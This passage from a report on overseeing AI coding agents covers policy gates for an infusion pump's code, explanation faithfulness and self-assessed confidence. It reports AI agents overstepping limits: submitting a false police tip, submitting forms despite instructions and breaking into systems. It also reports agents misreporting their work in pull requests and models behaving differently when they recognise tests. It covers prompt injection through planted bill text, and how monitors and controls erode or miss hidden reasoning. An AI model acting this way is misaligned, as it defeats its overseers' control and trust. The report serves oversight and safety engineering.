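    if change.status = approved
       and change.approver is in SAFETY_ENGINEERS
       and file is in change.files:
        ALLOW
    otherwise:
        DENY "no approved change lists this file"
if file is in OTHER_PROJECT_FILES:
    ALLOW
otherwise:
    DENY "unknown file"
```

The harness runs this check after the model proposes an action and before carrying it out. Suppose a safety engineer has approved change 212, which lists the files dose_limit and rate_alarm. The agent asks to write to dose_limit, which is a dosing file. All three conditions hold, so the harness makes the edit. The agent then asks to write to weight_store, another dosing file, which holds the patient's weight. Change 212 is approved but doesn't list weight_store, so the harness rejects the edit and returns the message. The agent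 can then finish without that edit, or a person can add weight_store to the change.

*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that works this way. The harness calls the engine before each proposed action, and if the engine denies the action, it identifies which value failed which condition. The harness also reports each completed action to the engine, so a rule can depend on earlier actions. For example, the manufacturer could block the agent from submitting a change unless the tests have passed since the agent's last edit.

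Finally, the software logs the verdict. Oracle outlines a conceptual design, with no results yet, that records the decision, the policy version, the relevant facts, the explanation and the time. An assessor could rerun version 3 of DOSE-7 on the logged facts for weight_store and should get the same denial.

DOSE-7 refuses any file it doesn't recognize. The harness should also refuse the agent's action if the policy software crashes, which engineers call failing closed. That default suits a programmer's computer but not the pump, because stopping the pump can also be dangerous.

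### Rules on code, actions and decisions

DOSE-7 is a permission, a rule about actions, but other rules apply to the code itself, whoever wrote it. MISRA C, a set of guidelines for C programs in cars and other critical systems, bans the standard functions for allocating memory while a program runs. A checking tool can find every call to those functions by name. MISRA C also forbids reading a variable before the program has given it a value. No tool can check this correctly for every possible program, so tools raise some false alarms or miss some violations. The guidelines label each rule as decidable or undecidable, so a team knows how far to trust a clean report.

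A third kind of rule settles decisions, often in a table that gives an outcome for each combination of conditions. Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, proposes using DMN (Decision Model and Notation), a standard way to write such decisions, alongside language models. Business leaders would own the logic, and engineers would look after the software that applies it. The pump manufacturer could use a table to decide what happens to a finished change:

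| Affects dosing code? | Prover accepted everything? | Score above the gate's threshold? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Either | Back to the agent |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Two human reviewers |
| No | Either | No | One human reviewer |
| No | Either | Yes | Accept, with random checks by people |

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, and a short program can confirm that each one matches exactly one row of the table. The confidence score has a role here, but a dosing change needs two reviewers whatever the score.

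### The same rule in a prompt

It is much easier to put DOSE-7 in the agent's instructions as an English sentence. The agent will often follow it, but nothing stops an edit that violates it.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared stating a policy in the prompt with enforcing it in software, using simulated customer service for an airline. The agent could change bookings under a written policy that, for instance, ruled out changes to basic-economy tickets. With the policy only in the prompt, 234 of the 353 actions that changed something (66%) broke it. With a software gate enforcing rules derived from the policy, 3 of 116 did. The number of compliant actions hardly changed (119 without the gate and 113 with it), so the drop in violations didn't come from blocking legitimate work. In a retail version, the violation rate fell from 31% to 7%.

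The 66% depends partly on a strict reading of when the agent needed the customer's confirmation, and a looser reading lowers it to 37%, which is still poor. The agent was an open model with 26 billion parameters. Another open model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse, with 87% of its actions breaking the policy. Yu and colleagues, who work for the company that built the gate, didn't test the best current models, which would probably follow the prompt more often.

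A prompt is also open to attack, because an outsider can plant instructions in text the agent reads, such as a bill or a bug report. In simulated banking tasks, planted instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 46.5% of attempts against the unprotected agent, and in none of 288 attempts when the gate was in place. The planted text could still influence the model, but it couldn't change the gate's rule, which allowed payments only to people the user had named or already paid.

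A company could instead have a second model read the conversation and judge each action. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt such a system, it made the airline simulations take 74% longer, whereas the software gate took microseconds per decision.

### Cases the rule leaves out

A policy engine enforces only the rules people write, and people forget cases. In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), one of the pages was a police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form, and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* quotes its invented claim to have seen someone near the street named on the page. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts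 and submitting destructive content, but they didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for such cases: "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company considers the cases it has found so far to have had minimal real-world impact.

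Software that enforced the same prohibitions would also have let the form through. A better policy would list what the agent may do, such as reading pages and following links, and block everything else. It would have stopped the tip even if nobody had thought of police websites. But it would also block harmless forms such as search boxes, so the team would soon have to write exceptions.

Another case from Anthropic's report shows the opposite problem, in which a rule existed but the prompt failed to enforce it. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite an instruction to stop before submission. A software check on the submit action would have blocked it.

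DOSE-7 has its own gap because it covers requests to write to a file but not requests to run a command. An agent could run a command that starts a script, and the script could overwrite weight_store without the harness receiving a write request. The manufacturer could close this gap by having the operating system block the write, whichever program attempts it.

### Mistakes in translation

A large company may have hundreds of pages of procedures, and using a language model to turn them into rules could save work. Yu and colleagues tried this and found that many of the resulting rules were unusable. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before eight actions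 that only look up information.

Their compiler catches such mistakes by comparing each proposed rule with the tool descriptions. It checks, for example, whether a rule blocks the action that would satisfy its condition, or depends on a value the tool never receives. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. Without them, most of the rules in the final sets would not have worked. A stronger model's rules still needed checking, since six of the 91 it proposed depended on values their tools don't receive.

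Developers will probably notice a rule that is too strict, because the agent gets stuck. A weak rule is harder to notice: if the translation of the pump sentence left out the line about safety engineers, anyone's approval would be enough, and all the legitimate work would still go through. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another policy system, warns that a rule can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Among other checks, it recommends mutation tests, in which the team deliberately damages a rule, for instance by deleting the safety-engineer line from DOSE-7, and reruns the rule's tests. If they all still pass, the tests don't cover that condition.

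*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes the automatic translation of a medical-records agent's 88-rule policy into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. One model wrote the Cedar rules, ordinary software checked them for errors and contradictions, and another model compared them with the original text. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand, and the automatic translation covered more. Rules can, however, be so strict that they make an agent useless.

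Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the new rules. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with basic tools tried to change a record. With two better-designed sets of tools, they blocked 94% and 99% of such runs. Mondl and colleagues, who work for a vendor, present this as evidence of coverage, but they didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job. Fewer live runs might fail, because a live agent can respond to a denial by asking for the missing confirmation. A hospital would still want that tested, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers turn off protections that get in the way too often.

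Replays can also reveal this problem before a rule takes effect. Yu and colleagues ran new rules over old transcripts of an agent working without a gate. One rule refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool in runs that had completed their task. The manufacturer could run DOSE-7 over last year's properly approved edits. If the rule refused many of them, either the rule or one of its lists would need correcting.

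### Facts that come from the agent

Even a perfect rule gives the wrong result when it receives false facts. If the agent could fill in the approval field itself, it could get past DOSE-7 by writing "approved", whether through a misreading or to finish the task. *VeriGuard* (2025) formally verifies its policy code, but in its experiments a language model extracts the facts the code receives. The weakness remains because the proof covers what the code does with those facts, not whether they are true.

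Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and from what the user says, never from the model's own claims. This is safer, but it can block legitimate actions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The gate couldn't distinguish a genuine bill from one written by an attacker, so it refused the payment. Success on tasks without an attack fell from 79% to 71%, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks.

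A fact can also come from a reliable database and be wrong. If a safety engineer approves change 212 without reading it, DOSE-7 will correctly find an approval. The rule establishes only that somebody approved the change, so the assurance case needs other evidence that they reviewed it.

### Turning mistakes into tests and rules

A team can't think of every case in advance, so it needs a way to learn from the ones it missed. After the pump's rounding error with the premature baby, the team should write a test that fails on the faulty version and run it on every later version. The test catches only this mistake or one very like it, but a rule on the code can cover more, for example by requiring every variable that holds a patient's weight to use grams. The team should also add rounding to its list of hazards so that someone looks for it in the next design.

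If reviewers keep fixing the same thing in the agent's code, the team can write a check for it. Incidents can also lead to new rules for people. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

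The Tribune reports that after the later incidents, Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the known cases, and they stopped every one. The company had updated the tools in response to those cases, so the result is weak evidence about how they would handle new kinds of incidents. A more informative test would build the tools using some of the incidents and then try them on the rest.

The process also depends on someone noticing when something goes wrong. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates for the police tip. The model sent it on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. A faulty dose limit that went unnoticed for that long could harm many patients, which is why near misses matter. A nurse who spots a strange limit and corrects it has prevented an injury, but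 the manufacturer learns of it only if the pump records the correction or the nurse reports it.

### When the model changes

An old threshold can be wrong for a new model, even if the new model is more accurate. The gate described earlier accepted 621 of 1,000 outputs, 31 of them wrong. Suppose a new model gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right instead of 810, but also gives nearly all its outputs higher scores. At the old threshold, the gate might accept 960 outputs, 80 of them wrong. The error rate among accepted outputs would rise from 5% to 8.3%, and reviewers would see only 20 of the 100 wrong outputs.

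The team should therefore choose the threshold again from a new record of scores and outcomes. Until then, people should review everything the model produces. The decision table shows the dependency clearly because the threshold is one of its inputs. The harness could disable the last row whenever the model's version differs from the one in the calibration record.

Tests can go out of date as well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes turning known failures into fixed sets of tasks and running them on each new generation of models. But newer models may recognize that a test environment is artificial even if earlier ones did not, and they may behave differently as a result. OpenAI therefore has to keep checking whether the results still match what its models do in real use.

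### How controls wear down

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined how such controls could weaken over months without any single part failing. The group, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, applied three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a coding agent inside an AI company. They built their example from public documents, so their findings are plausible scenarios, none of which they have confirmed in practice.

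Controls can weaken together through small, sensible decisions made under the same pressures. A team might grant a permission exception to meet a deadline and later grant more, or remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything real. Review requirements might stay the same as the number of changes grows. If permissions, monitoring and review each independently stop 90% of dangerous changes, one in 1,000 gets through. If each stops only 80%, eight in 1,000 get through, although a manager looking at any one control would see only a modest decline.

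Changing the model can suddenly leave a gap in monitoring, because people tuned the monitors to the old model's behaviour. Monitoring at the large AI companies also happens after the agent has finished. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses a model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of roughly 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read about 30 summaries a week. A warning may therefore arrive after someone has merged the code. A policy check before execution avoids this delay, but only for actions that its rules cover.

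In the slowest of these scenarios, an agent reads the existing code to see how to write more, and its own output becomes part of what it reads next time. After enough rounds, the agent's habits become the standard by which people and tools judge new code. If the pump agent always stored weights in whole kilograms, it would also write tests and documentation that assumed them. A later change that correctly used grams might fail those tests, and a reviewer might think the change was wrong. The workflow's independent tests guard against this if the manufacturer keeps them and reruns them on later changes.

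Carlucci and colleagues also found that companies' published safety documents describe how access rules are enforced but don't identify who keeps them up to date. Companies may well have such people and not mention them. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors track the number and age of exceptions, the time from alert to response, and the volume of agent-written changes relative to the number of reviewers. For DOSE-7, the manufacturer could name an owner for the rules and give every exception an expiry date, so that the original rule returns unless somebody justifies renewing the exception.

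## The view that people must be able to follow the work

A named owner for DOSE-7 can explain why the rule exists and why an exception to it is still open. The person who signs the pump's release has much more to explain if a child receives an overdose. A regulator, and perhaps a court, will ask why the software allowed it and why anyone thought the software was safe. Some engineers conclude that people must be able to follow an agent's work before it goes into a product, because otherwise nobody could answer for it.

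A chief engineer already signs for code they have never read, but they can ask the programmer who wrote it why it rounds a patient's weight, and hold the programmer to the answer. If an agent wrote the code, there may be no such person to ask. The model will produce an answer, but it may produce a different one the next day, and it bears no responsibility for either. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) says that accountability requires people to be able to justify actions and decisions to different audiences, with clear responsibility for each. On this view, somebody in the company has to understand the agent's code well enough to explain it and be held to that explanation.

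People who understand the code can also notice problems that nobody specified. For instance, a reviewer who had followed the design of the dose check might have caught the rounding of a premature baby's weight before the testers did. The company will also have to change the pump again, possibly in a hurry after an injury. If nobody understands the code by then, the company will depend on an agent to explain it as well as repair it.

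### What people mean by an explanation

"Explanation" can mean an agent's account of its reasoning, a trace from requirement to code and test, or evidence that a reviewer can reproduce. These can support very different claims.

An agent's account is text that the model generates about its own work. It can come before the code, in the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), or afterwards, in a summary or pull request description. For the dose check, the agent might write, "I replaced the fixed limit with 5 units per hour per kilogram, assuming that the stored weight is in kilograms." This is useful because it gives the reviewer an assumption to check. It doesn't establish that the stored weight is in kilograms, that the code matches the sentence, or even that the assumption influenced what the model wrote.

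A trace is a record that links each requirement to the code, tests and proofs that address it. It can show that the weight requirement has code and a test, or that an edit to the alarm file serves no requirement. If clinicians lower the limit from 5 units to 4, the trace lists what the team must change and retest. But a trace can't show that the code is correct, since an agent can write the right requirement number above the wrong formula.

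Rerunnable evidence is a test, proof or other check, together with everything someone needs to repeat it. For example, if a pump is supposed to limit a 10 kg child to 50 units per hour, a reviewer can enter that weight, request 100 units per hour, and see whether the pump refuses. The result, like a proof, is valid regardless of what the agent wrote about it, but it doesn't show that 50 units per hour is a safe limit for the child.

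### Traceability at a car supplier

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes how AUMOVIO, a German automotive supplier, traces code to its requirements. Comments above each function in the code cite requirement numbers, and a separate database called DOORS holds the full text of each requirement. A program looks up the numbers and adds the full text to the model's input, along with any diagram of the required behaviour. A reviewer can use the same numbers to look up the requirements.

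One of their examples is a function that checks engine data against two requirements. The first sets a range of 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute. The second requires the software to monitor the coolant temperature and trigger protective measures above 110 degrees. The code compares both values with their limits, and a comment beside each check gives the requirement's number. But when the temperature is too high, the function only sets an error code, so any protective measure depends on other code that reads it. A reviewer who only counted the links between requirements and code would find both requirements covered, and would have to read the linked text to notice that this function doesn't trigger the protective measures itself.

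Zinovyeva and colleagues built an assistant for AUMOVIO's C and C++ code with three tools: generate, edit and verify. The verify tool checks code against rules that resemble the industry standards MISRA and AUTOSAR. In most coding agents, the model determines when to run such a check. This assistant also let developers run it themselves, on any code, because a model is not a reliable judge of whether its own code needs checking.

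To measure the models, the group turned the rules into simple text-pattern checkers and ran them on 822 functions. The table gives the average number of violations per function. "Fine-tuned" means the group trained the model further on AUMOVIO's code.

| Source of the code | C: coding rules | C: architecture rules | C++: coding rules | C++: architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, rules and context in the prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
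| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rules and context in the prompt | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, rules and context in the prompt | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model scored better than the engineers whose code AUMOVIO had shipped in vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against taking this at face value. The models' code repeatedly checked that a memory address was valid before using it, and the checkers give better scores to code that does this. Engineers often leave the check out because another part of the program has already made it, which a text-pattern checker can't detect. The extra checks also take up memory and complicate timing analysis. Nobody compiled the generated functions, ran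 unit tests on them or checked them against the requirements in the prompt, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the code works.

Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own production work for two weeks and completed a survey. The verify tool was the most used, but only by four selections to three each for generate and edit. Developers also ran verify on code that people had written, which is more informative because it suggests that they found the tool useful in its own right. One developer said that the output always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said "sometimes" and one said "never".

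So the developers didn't fully trust the output despite its good scores, which seems sensible given what the scores measure. The pilot can't support much more than that. The participants were volunteers, and the group kept no record of how often they used each tool or whether they kept the generated code. Most of the group also worked for Amazon Web Services, which supplied the cloud services behind the assistant. Four developers used the assistant daily and four rarely, so the average experience may describe few of them.

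### Choosing what the reviewer sees

An agent can produce a long record of searches, edits and failed tests for a single change. Aleti and colleagues argue that showing developers the whole record would be neither scalable nor useful, and that people can't inspect all the code. They propose evidence-centred inspection, in which the reviewer judges whether there is enough justification to rely on an output instead of mainly reading it. The reviewer would see whether the code matches its requirements, the reasons for the main decisions, and any assumptions or known weaknesses. New tools would condense the agent's activity into these items and link each one to its source.

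For the dose check, the result might fit on one page, with the requirement, the changed files, the proof result and the tests for several body weights. It would also list the assumption that weights are whole kilograms, along with the agent's reason for rejecting grams, which was that the change would affect other files. A reviewer could easily miss the rounding in the code but would have a decent chance of questioning it in a list of five assumptions.

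Aleti and colleagues also use "verification" to mean more than checking software against its specification. They include checking whether the agent planned its work and used its tools appropriately, and whether it represents its own uncertainty accurately. Their proposal is a vision paper with no data, so nobody yet knows whether reviewers would catch more mistakes this way.

If the agent selects the evidence, it can leave out an assumption that matters, and the page will still look complete. It is safer for the team to decide in advance what the page must contain and have ordinary software fill in the changed files, the requirement links and the test results. The agent would supply only the reasons and assumptions, which the page would label as the agent's own account.

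Aleti and colleagues also propose treating deployed code as provisional, with agents continuously reviewing its behaviour in use. This fits a pump less well. The manufacturer should collect such data, but it can't treat a dose limit as provisional while the pump is delivering a drug to a patient.

### How an explanation can mislead a reviewer

Reviewers usually receive the agent's account with the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this makes the review less independent, because a reviewer who reads the account first tends to confirm the agent's stated intention instead of evaluating the code afresh, an effect psychologists call anchoring. More time wouldn't necessarily help, since a careful reviewer has still read the same account. If the account describes a limit per kilogram, the reviewer will look for a multiplication by weight, find it, and perhaps never check which unit the weight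 is in.

This is another of their unconfirmed scenarios, but experiments on other tasks make it plausible. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites work in which explanations made people rely on AI advice more, whether or not the advice was right. It also describes 22 professional analysts who checked AI-generated analyses. They first looked at what the tool had done, and considered whether the results made sense only after something looked wrong. A fluent explanation could delay that second check by making the analysis look normal.

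For code review, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment with 34 participants. Fuller explanations raised trust in an AI review tool, but participants followed its recommendations most often when the explanations were moderately detailed. Some participants gave agreement with the AI as a reason for their decision, and all of them had seen explanations. The design couldn't show whether explanations help people catch a wrong recommendation. The experiment measured only trust, which Aleti and colleagues define as a person's decision to rely on a system, and not what they call trustworthiness, the properties that justify relying on it.

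*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that must hold at that point in the program. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy but incorrect ones with only 49%, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Adding plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

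If each judgment was a simple accept or reject, the programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio of their approval is therefore about

0.74 / 0.51 ≈ 1.5.

That is hardly stronger evidence than the high scores from GPT-5.2-Codex, with a ratio of about 1.3. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and an expert reviewing familiar code would probably do better than these programmers. But a team that rejects an agent's confidence as weak evidence should also measure how well its own reviewers do.

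Using an AI as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which the description of a change systematically swayed automated security reviews. An attacker who could practise on a copy of the review system succeeded in every case tested. Anthropic reported in 2026 that, in one security incident, an AI reviewer flagged far fewer of a model's actions when it saw the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and results. In another incident, however, the reasoning exposed the harm.

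### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the output

An account is faithful if it reflects what led to the output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways a chain of thought can fail to be faithful. The model may reach an answer and then generate a justification for it. The written steps may help the model produce an answer without showing how it did so. The text may also carry information in a hidden code.

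*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by removing one sentence at a time from their reasoning to see whether the answer changed. For most general-purpose models, it changed less than 18% of the time, so most of the sentences were unnecessary. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, did better. A reasoning mode alone wasn't enough, since in one of the two tests Grok-4's steps mattered less with its reasoning mode on than off.

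In those two tests, models classified the sentiment of short texts and solved school mathematics problems. A model may not need written steps to recognize a complaint, so the result could exaggerate the problem for a long programming job. Removing one sentence can also leave the answer unchanged because another sentence repeats the point.

Other methods have given mixed results. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. Faithfulness varied with the model and the task. In another method, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. In one such study, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but the study used only this type of hint and only multiple-choice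 questions. As its title suggests, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) gives a further reason not to rely on any single figure.

A manufacturer can't look up the answer for its model either. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they differ in how they measure faithfulness and present the results.

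Nobody can be confident that the reason a model gives for its work was the real one. This weakens the demand for accountability if it means that people must know why the model wrote what it did. Suppose the pump agent writes, "I used whole kilograms because the bed scale reports them." A reviewer can check what the scale reports, but not whether that was the agent's reason. An investigator who asked the model after an accident would have the same difficulty.

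### Descriptions and reviews under volume

A pull request description is easier to test than a chain of thought, because people can compare it with the changed files. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. It scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the types of file mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the task. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code.

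The method missed about 45% of the mismatches that people had found in a validation sample, and about a quarter of the requests it flagged there were false alarms. If those error rates held for the whole collection, the true mismatch rate would be nearer 2.4%. Mismatch rates also ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

People classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. The most common fault (45%) was describing changes that the agent hadn't made, and another 22% left out significant changes. The omissions are more worrying for the pump, because a reviewer who looks for a promised test will find that it doesn't exist, but has no similar reason to look for an unmentioned edit to the alarm.

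Teams accepted 28% of the mismatched requests, compared with 80% of the others. This suggests that reviewers catch many mismatches, though most of the gap comes from Copilot, which submitted 234 of the 406 mismatched requests and had only 8 accepted. Many of Copilot's requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Excluding Copilot, teams accepted 107 of 172 mismatched requests, or 62%, compared with 82% of the rest. Some of the code they accepted may have been good even though its description was a poor guide to it.

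Other studies report more favorable results for agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) automatically compared the meaning of descriptions with that of the code changes. On one measure, where 1 is a perfect match, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual saved changes better than people did, but people summarized whole pull requests better. However, similarity scores can miss mismatches that matter for safety. A description that mentions kilograms would probably score almost as well if the code used pounds.

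The requests with matching descriptions averaged 0.74 reviews each. Reviews come in whole numbers, so at least 26% of these requests had none on record. The projects were open source, and some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a formal review, but the figure fits the earlier company data on approvals without comments.

People who want every change to be understandable can slow the agent down. Suppose the manufacturer has three qualified reviewers, each with six hours a week for reviews, and a proper reading takes 45 minutes. They can follow 24 changes a week. If the agent submits 60, either 36 must wait or each gets only 18 minutes. On this view, the company should merge 24 a week and treat that number as a limit on how fast it can safely use the agent. This position is coherent, but it gives up much of the speed the company wanted from an agent.

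### Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account

The objections about anchoring and unfaithful reasoning apply mainly to the agent's account of its work, and much less to traces and evidence that can be rerun. Ordinary software can list every changed file, find the alarm edit that the description left out, and report that no requirement calls for it. A test of the 10 kg child case gives the same result whether or not the agent's chain of thought was faithful, and however persuasively the agent described its work.

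The team can also check the links in a trace with mutation tests like those for DOSE-7, by damaging the line of code that enforces the weight limit and rerunning the tests linked to that requirement. If the tests all still pass, they don't check the limit, even though the trace links them to it.

Someone still has to judge whether a test or contract checks the right thing, and Kaufman's programmers were bad at judging assertions that an AI had written. Reading an agent's contract may anchor a reviewer in the same way as reading the agent's summary. People should therefore write the most important checks, or at least work out the expected results, before they see the agent's version. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a supporting experiment, in which making people engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced their overreliance but took them more effort.

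For the dose check, the reviewer could work out the limits for several body weights from the requirement, run the software, and find that it allows too high a dose for a premature baby. If they read the agent's account only after that, the assumption about whole kilograms would help them locate the fault and would be less likely to persuade them that there wasn't one.

If asked how they knew that a 10 kg child couldn't receive 100 units per hour, a signer with this evidence can produce the requirement, their own calculation, the proof and the test. If a child is injured anyway, investigators can repeat each step and find out which one was wrong. They can correct the pump even if they never learn why the model chose whole kilograms.

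## Whether agents can tell when their work is wrong

The manufacturer can gather that much evidence for the dose check, but hardly for every alarm message and log format. It would like to use the agent's confidence score to decide which of those changes people review. This saves work safely only if the score usually drops when the code is wrong. People who would use measured confidence think it does, while people who trust only independent checks doubt it. Tests on real programming tasks mostly support the doubters.

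### Predictions before, during and after the work

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues published one of the most direct tests of whether agents can tell when their work is wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and fresh copies of each model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, a copy could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work, a copy saw the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, a copy read the finished patch. In another version, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

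| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before the work | Predicted after it | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every model's average estimate is far too high. A team that knew each model's overall success rate could have done better by forecasting that rate for every task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a constant forecast of 35% has a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23, while the model's own estimates scored between 0.31 and 0.40. The other two models' estimates also did worse than a constant forecast.

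The scores barely ranked working patches above failing ones, which they would need to do for recalibration to correct the overconfidence. The next table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, with the 95% confidence intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report.

| Model | Before the work | After it | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
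| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

Nearly all the intervals include 0.5. Each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the scores were useless or slightly useful. The scores are unlikely to be very good, since none of the intervals goes above 0.78.

Reading the finished patch didn't seem to improve the estimates. Those made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, although the differences could be chance. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, one copy of the model estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as finding the exact name of the setting. Another copy read the plausible-looking patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

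Estimates during the work fell as the runs went on, from 58% to 17% for Claude and from 67% to 47% for GPT. They fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, and slightly more on the successful runs for Claude, so the drop doesn't show that an agent noticed it was in trouble.

Asking reviewers to find bugs, rather than to approve the patch, helped more. It cut the share of failing patches that scored 0.7 or higher from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost. One failing patch was a one-line change to a library catalogue. An ordinary reviewer scored it 0.85. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and scored it 0.25.

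For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more on failing patches (by 0.18 and 0.16) than on working ones (by 0.05 and 0.08), though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered both by almost the same amount (0.12 and 0.11), so it did not help identify the failing patches. Platt scaling GPT's ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But the ordinary estimates ranked patches so poorly that scaling probably moved nearly all of them close to 35%, another case of bucket collapse.

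Agreement between the models was no more reliable. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### How far broken tasks could explain the gap

These figures rely on the benchmark's hidden tests to determine whether an agent's work is correct, and those tests are often wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with human oversight found 27.4% of the tasks broken, human engineers found 34.1%, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, so they reject working code. An agent that predicted success on such a task may have been right even though its code failed the tests.

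Suppose the tests for 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and rejected a correct patch each time. GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate would be 65% instead of 35%, and the gap between its predictions and its success rate would shrink from 38 points to 8. A milder assumption is that the broken tests rejected every patch, but the agent did as well on those 30 tasks as on the other 70. Its true success rate would then be 35 / 70 = 50%.

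| Model | Gap as reported | Gap if all 30 rejected patches were correct | Gap if the agent did equally well on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 points | 8 points | 23 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 25 points | 46 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 4 points | 22 points |

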